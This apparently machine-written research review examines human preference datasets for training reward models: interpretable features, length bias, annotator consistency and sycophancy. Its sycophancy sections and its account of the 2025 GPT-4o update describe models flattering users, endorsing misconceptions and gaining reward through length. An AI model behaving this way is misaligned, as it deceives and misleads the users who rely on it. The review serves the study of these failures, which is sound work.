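On Community Alignment, prose has a win-rate change of −48 percentage points. This is the difference between prose's predicted chance of beating a list, about 26%, and a list's predicted chance of beating prose, about 74%. The two chances add up to about 100% because the researchers assign the labels A and B at random. Compared with an even contest, prose therefore lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 26%, not to 2%, so the shift is half as large as the reported figure. It applies only to the 16% of pairs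 in which this feature is active.

In the bike-tour pair, B is the response written in prose, so the regression predicts about a 74% chance that the annotator will choose A, adjusted slightly for length. The annotator did choose A, which fits that prediction.

Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them. A correlation may be enough to predict what a reward model will learn, since the model trains on the same correlations. But each regression contains only one feature, so the estimates for overlapping features can reflect the same choices. Community Alignment has a second prose feature, for answers without an outline or letter template, with a win-rate change of −35 points. Adding this to the first feature's −48 would count part of the effect twice.

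A single average can also hide opposite preferences. Suppose people prefer lists 80% of the time when they ask for a travel plan and 20% when they ask for a condolence letter. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the win-rate change is zero. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) examines this problem in the text-analysis method that the preference version is based on. In its example from American political speech, mentions of national parks help to predict a speaker's party only because public land is unevenly distributed across states.

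They then planted known differences in collections of congressional bills and tried to recover them. When the topics of interest were scarce in one of the two collections, the standard method's descriptions scored 0.39 out of 1 for similarity to the planted differences. Comparing texts only within the same topic and giving rare topics more weight raised the score to 0.73. When a difference ran in opposite directions before and after 2011, only a method that estimated a separate effect for each period could recover it. The regressions on preference data adjust only for length, so both problems could affect them.

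Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may decide annotators' choices on them and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. For example, "Rest for two days" and "rest for two weeks" have similar embeddings, even if only one is right. Because these questions were removed, the features provide no evidence about whether annotators reward correct answers to them.

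### How much of the choices the features capture

If the features describe what annotators respond to, they should predict the annotators' choices. To test this, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on all the features together and compared it with a fine-tuned reward model. Across five datasets, the regression had a mean AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so it is fairer to compare how far each exceeds 0.5. On HH-RLHF, for example, the regression achieved (0.587 − 0.5) / (0.789 − 0.5) = 30% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

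| Dataset | Features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 67% in the paper's summary is an average, and the share differs greatly between LMArena and HH-RLHF. On LMArena, a few readable features predict votes almost as well as a reward model with 3 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, they do little better than guessing, so a list of that dataset's features leaves out most of what the reward model can predict.

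The middle column helps show where the loss occurs. On HH-RLHF, the embeddings keep only 51% of the reward model's gain, and the autoencoder keeps 59% of that, which gives the overall 30%. Better features could recover at most what the autoencoder loses. Recovering what the embeddings lose requires a richer representation of the text, probably one that includes the prompt. On PRISM, almost all of the loss occurs in the embeddings, and the autoencoder keeps 98% of their gain.

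The percentages are shares of what a reward model can predict, so 67% doesn't mean that the features explain 67% of choices. The reward models are far from perfect, and LMArena has the highest share partly because its reward model has the lowest AUC of the five.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 abstract on an earlier version of the method, reports that just five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict in each of six datasets.

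### Checks against people, simpler methods and repeat runs

Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing, and these explanations provide a check on the features because the autoencoder never received them. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs and had GPT-5 judge whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four randomly chosen inactive features. In one exchange about a bike tour, the annotator wrote that "the list format" made the route easier to read, which matches the feature for lists and prose.

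The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features often concern what annotators noticed. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the judge ignored whether a comment was positive or negative, so praise for bullets and complaints about them both counted as matches. The 33.3% also shows how easily a broad feature such as "concrete, practical suggestions" can match a brief comment. About 40% of the explanations mentioned none of the four features. Some of those annotators may have cared about something the features don't capture, while others may have described their reasons badly.

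Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated the features that best predicted choices. The team took the top ten from each of five datasets, this time with PKU-SafeRLHF in place of PRISM, and kept the 47 that remained significant when tested together. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The team calls this a "sniff test", which is about right, because the raters judged whether a description was clear and worth exploring, and an inaccurate description could be both.

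To test whether the autoencoder is necessary, Movva and colleagues replaced it with two simpler methods and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. One used the 32 entries of the embedding difference that varied most. The other used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. PCA gives every pair a value on all 32 directions, so nothing in the method makes a direction correspond to a single recognisable property.

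| Method | Mean fidelity | Well-described features, out of 32 | Well-described and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Most variable embedding entries | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

These averages over all seven datasets differ slightly from other counts in the paper. The published feature lists contain about 23 well-described features per dataset, and the experiment on the number of features gives a lower share of distinct ones. The counts probably depend on the run and the exact criteria, but this variation is too small to explain the autoencoder's lead over PCA.

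Wedgwood and colleagues obtained a similar result with 27,734 pairs combined from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the winners, so the results describe the preferences of AI judges. The autoencoder produced 18 well-described features, compared with four from PCA. PCA predicted the judges' choices slightly better, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 against the autoencoder's 0.61 to 0.66.

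They also tried training a small network on the labels first and extracting features from its last hidden layer. The AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of the 32 features could be reliably described in words. That network also received the prompt, which the autoencoder did not, so the difference in AUC can't be attributed to readability alone. The comparison does show that the readable features leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. In a milder version of this approach, they trained a larger autoencoder and kept the 32 features that best predicted the labels. This raised the AUC by no more than 0.02 and left between 7 and 17 readable features.

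There is less evidence on whether the features are stable across runs. An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run could produce a different list. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random starting points and matched each feature in one to the feature with the most similar description in the other. They did the same after switching to a different embedding model. They report that the matches were generally close, and their examples mostly support this. For example, when they changed the embedding model, "explicitly references physical harm, punishment, or death" was matched to "explicitly talks about harming, hurting, or causing suffering to others".

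Other matches are looser. The researchers matched a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act to one for brief replies without specific details, which doesn't mention harm. Picking the most similar description always produces a match, and the researchers give examples but no overall measure of agreement. They also tested only HH-RLHF, the dataset on which the features predict choices worst. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can function similarly without learning reproducible features, so similar AUCs wouldn't show that the runs had learned the same features. It is worth checking that a feature reappears in a second run before acting on it.

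### Asking a language model for principles directly

An older method skips embeddings and autoencoders. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start from the judgements and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

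find the constitution c that maximises agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M assigns when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs where the two labels match.

Their algorithm first gives a language model one labelled pair at a time and prompts it to propose principles that could explain the choice. For the bike tour it might propose "select the response that provides a numbered list format". Many proposals mean nearly the same thing, so the algorithm groups them by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to each pair in the dataset and records whether the principle favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant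 to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the others by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and the top n become the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the principles carry information about the labels by reversing every label in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, its choices matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs, so the principles must have conveyed information about the labels that contradicted the model's default choices. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering of principles, the constitutions did no better than chance on reversed labels.

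The two methods report results on different scales. On LMArena data, the numbered-list principle picks the winner in 62.3% of the pairs to which it applies. The corresponding win-rate change would be about 24 points (62 − 38). This figure is not adjusted for length, because Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't make that adjustment.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the ten strongest features or principles from each. They counted how many predicted the labels with statistical significance, first in a separate regression for each method and then in one regression with all twenty. The second count shows how many add predictive information that the other method's ten don't provide.

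| Dataset | Autoencoder, own regression | Inverse Constitutional AI, own regression | Autoencoder, joint regression | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

The newer method's developers ran this comparison. They used the published code and settings for the older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, except that they asked for ten principles instead of the default five. Nobody with a stake in the older method tuned it for these datasets. The measure also penalises repetitive lists, because the regression divides one effect between two versions of the same principle. That is fair for a summary of a dataset, but it favours a method that produces specific, distinct features.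 Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics, and on LMArena it missed both the preference for formatted answers and the votes for unsafe ones.

The older method did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and AI labeled together. In the joint regression, all eight of the older method's significant principles remained predictive, but only four of the autoencoder's eight features did.

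The choice between the methods also depends on the purpose. Inverse Constitutional AI can work with a few dozen pairs, and Findeis and colleagues applied it to individual LMArena users with 9 and 12 votes. But it derives principles from labelled choices, so it can't list how responses differ before anyone has chosen between them. Like the autoencoder, it also has difficulty identifying what caused those choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that annotators followed any of them.

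## What do annotators' choices reward?

Three studies from 2023 tested whether annotators reward length, agreement with the user, and assertiveness. Later work broadly supports the findings on length and assertiveness but narrows the one on agreement.

### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer response in a pair was also the chosen one. The figure was 55.7% in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, labeled by users' votes. It was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, where the labels don't come from people's choices. A language model wrote one response after a prompt for a good answer and the other after a prompt for a bad one, and the first was labeled as chosen.

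The reward model trained on WebGPT depended heavily on length, even though the split was only 56–44. Its scores for eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning against those scores lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When answers of similar length from before and after training were compared, only 2% of the improvement in score remained, so nearly all of it had come from writing more. On RLCD, 27% of the improvement remained, and on Stack Exchange, 53% did.

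Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the reward model's scores. Length alone doesn't explain this preference, since the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that training for length, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, also made the answers more descriptive.

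Balancing the data by length had mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. On Stack Exchange, the model trained on balanced data wrote shorter answers, and AI judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time.

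Shu and colleagues' participants also tended to choose the longer hint when the difference in length was large. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that length, refusals and toxicity each have weak effects on HH-RLHF but together influence what a reward model learns.

### Agreement with the user

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. To find out whether annotators encourage it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 properties, such as which response was more truthful. A regression on these properties predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive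 properties, though not always the top one. But no single property moved a response's chance of being chosen more than about six percentage points from 50%, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, paired a reply explaining the user's mistake with a persuasive reply endorsing it. Crowdworkers without internet access usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. It scored the endorsement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was deliberately tough, since each endorsement was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

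The regression didn't separate flattery from warranted agreement, such as agreeing with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items. The "gap" in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so.

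| | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

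Ties, where both responses are equally agreeable, make the overall gaps look smaller. When the responses differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time on HH-RLHF and LMArena and 52% on Community Alignment. Community Alignment gives annotators fewer chances to choose the more agreeable response, and they favour it only slightly when they can.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, since the gap shrank to 3.4 points for invalid moral claims, but it fits LMArena poorly. In LMArena, the gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, the largest in their main breakdown, and the gap across all claims rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. LMArena's voters may care more about being agreed with because they are judging replies to their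 own claims, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote their requests as paid work. This explanation is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in topics and models.

AI judges can reward agreement too, depending on their instructions. The same researchers had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that favoured the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. The models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite. Inappropriate agreement was higher for all 20 values, but the team had picked them because they seemed likely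 to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked the answers that contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

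| Instructed tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most errors in those same answers. The researchers weren't neutral judges and checked only 300 examples for each type of error, but the difference is large.

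Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This is weaker evidence that raters reward assertiveness, because good answers may sound more assertive. Preferring confident answers and failing to notice their mistakes are separate problems, though both can lead raters to choose a confident wrong answer.

### What automated discovery found

The table lists some of the largest win-rate changes that Movva and colleagues found in each dataset, in percentage points and adjusted for length. The second column gives the number of well-described features that predict choices with statistical significance.

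| Dataset and source of labels | Predictive features | Raises the chance of winning | Lowers the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena: users' votes | 7 of 22 | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Community Alignment: paid annotators | 29 of 31 | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
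| HH-RLHF: paid crowdworkers | 15 of 24 | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM: paid participants | 13 of 23 | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32); declining to give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
| Reddit: forum votes | 12 of 25 | Concise, direct advice (+31); long explanation or anecdote (+29) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
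| PKU-SafeRLHF: people and AI jointly | 7 of 16 | Reflective, essay-style response (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34); brief reply without explanation (−28) |
| Tulu 3 mixture: AI judge | 15 of 19 | Fluent language (+43); direct, relevant answer (+41) | Short, minimal response (−34); remarks about being an AI (−20) |

Direct, relevant answers do well in almost every dataset, whether people or AI models supply the labels. Structured formatting also does well in several datasets, but the evidence is less consistent. LMArena's voters, Community Alignment's annotators and Tulu 3's AI judge clearly favour it. But HH-RLHF's list of features includes none about formatting, and on PRISM a response without lists or step-by-step instructions has an estimated advantage of 5 points.

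Most other preferences are specific to one dataset. PRISM's participants, who often discussed abortion or religion, wanted the chatbot to engage with contested questions without taking a side too firmly. They liked substantive information about abortion (+11) and neutral discussion of religion (+9), and disliked both definitive opinions (−8) and refusals to express any opinion (−14).

Small effects are easier to detect in larger datasets, and Community Alignment is the largest of these, so the number of predictive features doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Short descriptions of features can also mislead, so finding out what voters liked requires reading the comments themselves. For example, Reddit voters appear to reward both concise advice and long explanations, but a third feature, for detailed multi-sentence responses, has a negative effect of 10 points.

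None of the seven lists has a feature for agreeing with the user's beliefs. The autoencoder receives only the responses, and you usually need the user's message to tell whether a response agrees with it. Tests for particular properties, such as sycophancy, are therefore still necessary.

### When datasets disagree

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the lists can't be compared line by line. To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features. They had GPT-5 mini judge which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then used the human choices to estimate each feature's win-rate change as before.

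Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas PRISM's participants penalised it more than any other feature in the comparison. A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences gained votes on Reddit but made a response less likely to be preferred on Community Alignment. HH-RLHF's workers preferred responses that refused unethical requests, while LMArena's users tended to vote against refusals.

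Developers commonly mix such datasets for training. Suppose that informal responses win 70% of 1,000 pairs from one dataset and 30% of 1,000 pairs from another. In the combined data they win half the time, so training a reward model with a single weight for informality would set that weight to zero, which matches neither group's preferences. If the first dataset supplied 3,000 pairs instead, informal responses would win 60% overall. The model's predicted win rate would then be 10 points too low for the first group and 30 points too high for the second, because the first dataset was larger.

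A real reward model also receives the prompt, so it might learn when each tone is suitable. People may enjoy a joke about a film and dislike one about abortion, so some reversals could come from differences in topic rather than differences between people. In that case, a mixture could teach a model something useful about context. But if two groups want different answers to the same kind of question, and nothing in the prompt identifies the group, standard training can't represent both preferences. Movva and colleagues didn't train models on such mixtures, so their results show that the labels conflict but not how much the conflict harms a trained model.

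### Why a penalty on sustainability isn't a value

Community Alignment's 34-point penalty for sustainability means that responses emphasising it lost about two-thirds of their comparisons. The most likely reason is that many of them brought up sustainability when the user had asked for something else, such as an outfit for a formal event.

The rest of the feature list supports this explanation. Responses did better when they didn't emphasise community ties (+20) or technological solutions (+19) and when they avoided economic framing (+14). They did worse when they focused on luxury (−10) or on well-being and relaxation (−10). A dislike of unrequested themes would explain the whole pattern, whereas it would be odd for the same people to object to all of these themes in themselves.

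Irrelevance may not be the only reason for the penalty. One user asked what was driving the growth of remote work. The rejected response named environmental concerns, which does answer the question, and the chosen one named well-being and work–life balance. The annotator may just have found the environmental reason less convincing. The penalty also varied with annotators' politics and country, so their values could explain part of it.

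Suppose someone asks how to cut their household's carbon emissions. The annotators might well want a reply about sustainability, but we can't tell from pairs about outfits. A reward model trained on those pairs may penalize phrases such as "eco-friendly", because responses containing them usually lost. If it applied the full penalty to the carbon question, it would give the useful reply only a one-in-three chance of beating an equally good one that avoided the subject. To prevent this, a developer needs pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the responses differ in how they handle it. Movva and colleagues warn of this kind of error but didn't test whether a trained model makes it.

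### HH-RLHF's penalty on uncertainty

The same problem arises with expressions of uncertainty. In 23% of HH-RLHF's pairs, one response "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer", and that response is 14 points less likely to win. This description covers two behaviours that users would judge differently. If a user asks how long to rest a sprained ankle, an assistant could explain that the time depends on the severity and give a range for each case, or it could reply that it isn't sure what the user means. Annotators have good reason to reject the second reply, but a model trained on their choices may learn to avoid the first one too.

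Results from other datasets suggest that people mainly object to not getting an answer. On Community Alignment, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances had almost no effect (+1). PRISM's participants penalised responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering (−10), but they also penalised definitive opinions. Even on HH-RLHF, the results for clarifying questions are mixed, since giving advice instead of asking them gained 7 points, but a feature that includes *targeted* clarifying questions gained 6.

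A reward model can still learn the simpler rule that answers expressing doubt should score lower. Movva and colleagues connect this penalty on doubt to an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. Collecting more labels from similar annotators may not correct this, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers noticed few mistakes in answers that sounded authoritative.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

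On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a change to how the model used memory of past conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

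This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Thumbs ratings also differ from preference pairs, because the user judges a single answer without seeing an alternative. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with no further training.

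User approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it on that basis, a decision it later called wrong. Both the added training signal and the trial relied on whether users liked the answers, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault that users liked.

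## Do annotators' choices reflect stable preferences?

The win-rate changes in the previous section come from choices that annotators made once. Most preference datasets never ask the same person to judge the same responses twice, so a label may record a lasting preference, a passing impression or a guess. Survey researchers have studied this problem for sixty years. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that research to preference data and argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. The paper's headline figures overstate the evidence, but a small repeat test of pairwise choices suggests that the problem is real.

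### Answering without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, and many people's answers changed as if at random. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results substantially. Similarly, an annotator who has to pick A or B may choose one without having a preference.

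Another problem is that people may care about a question without having already ranked the options. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that they then construct a ranking while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, so their answer depends on how the question is asked. In gambling experiments in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

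### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to sort annotators' answers into four categories.

| Category | What the answer records | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Scores for the same item vary widely, though nothing in it gives a reason to | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | Answers change with the wording or with whichever quality stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
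| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a flaw in the task | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly still unsettled | Answers stay much the same across times and wordings | Use for training |

Each of their consistency tests changes something that shouldn't affect a genuine preference. Repeating an item later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two responses can reveal artefacts, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. Another test checks whether a person takes a coherent position across different items about the same value. For pairwise choices, the score is the share of repeated items that get the same answer, and random choice would give about 50%. For ratings on a 100-point scale, the researchers count two ratings within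 15 points of each other as the same.

The tests match the categories only loosely, because a constructed preference can also change from one day to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference may look exactly like a non-attitude. To separate the two, they ask whether anyone could plausibly care about the content.

None of these tests can detect when annotators understand the question differently. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and always picks the reply that lists benefits to claim. Another takes it to mean supportive and always picks the sympathetic reply. Both would pass every test, yet their labels measure different things. To discover this, a developer would have to interview annotators about how they read the instructions, or check statistically whether particular items work differently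 for different groups.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM allows a partial test, because some participants rated the same reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given on nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. From these, they selected the 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model, and classified each by hand.

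Of the 44 pairs, 25 (57%) were judged non-attitudes. For example, one participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another 14 pairs (32%) were judged constructed preferences. In one of these, a participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. Four pairs were judged artefacts, including scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The last pair was judged a genuine but unsettled view about a chatbot agreeing with a political statement.

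The 57% describes only 44 pairs, which the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it doesn't mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. Part of the result also comes from how they classified the pairs. They counted all 18 inconsistent pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they saw no reason for anyone to have a preference about such exchanges.

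A more basic problem with the figure of 136 is that only 65 of those pairs compare scores for the same reply to the same prompt. Another 70 compare scores for different replies to the same prompt, and liking one reply more than another isn't inconsistent. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, 55% of 43,933 pairs counted as inconsistent. The same problem may inflate that figure, since participants usually rated more than one reply to each prompt.

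Some of the 44 pairs of identical replies may have appeared together on one screen rather than on separate occasions, because both replies on PRISM's later turns came from the same model and short ones will sometimes match. The task took 70 minutes on average, so most genuine repeats were probably much closer together than the interviews Converse studied. Kirk and colleagues also hid the slider's number from participants, which makes a score hard to reproduce. These factors could explain some of the smaller differences in scores, but not a greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100.

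### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The test of wording uses *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They saw no replies to the prompts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs, three of which they considered equivalent.

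On the equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Three pairs are a narrow basis for a general claim, and a single researcher decided that the two items in each pair were equivalent. The results also varied by topic. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of ratings for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for the reactor requests.

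The annotators as a group also rated the two reactor requests differently, with averages of 80 and 65. Wording alone may have caused this, or people may have thought that raising a reactor's power output sounded more like ordinary engineering. The second explanation is possible because some of the similar prompts may have been meant to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

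The paper also reports that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent, but this count covers all seven prompt pairs, including the four that the researchers didn't consider equivalent. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 were cases where an annotator correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

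To test whether inconsistency affects overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues split PluriHarms' annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts.

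In the appendix, the judgement flipped for 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half did. The paper doesn't reconcile the lower 11% figure with the 18.6%. It also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but this is the difference between the two halves' averages. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

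The way the researchers measured consistency raises a larger doubt. With no repeated prompts to use, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. If an annotator gives 5 to a question about privacy law and 95 to a request for help with stalking, the difference shows good judgement but raises their inconsistency score, whereas giving every privacy prompt 90 would earn a perfect score of zero.

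This could partly explain why annotators with lower ratios also rated prompts as more harmful (a correlation of −0.65). The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can change a majority vote, but that would also happen if everyone's views were perfectly stable, so it doesn't show that unstable preferences caused the changes. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

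### Noise, inattention or no preference

Developers could try to handle unstable answers with better statistical models of noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that the four categories need different treatment. Extra parameters can't recover a preference from someone who has none, whereas a constructed preference may be informative if the question stays the same. This is a good reason to find out what causes the noise. They also argue that the errors lean towards more permissive harm judgements, which standard noise models handle badly. This argument is weaker because it relies on the within-theme ratio.

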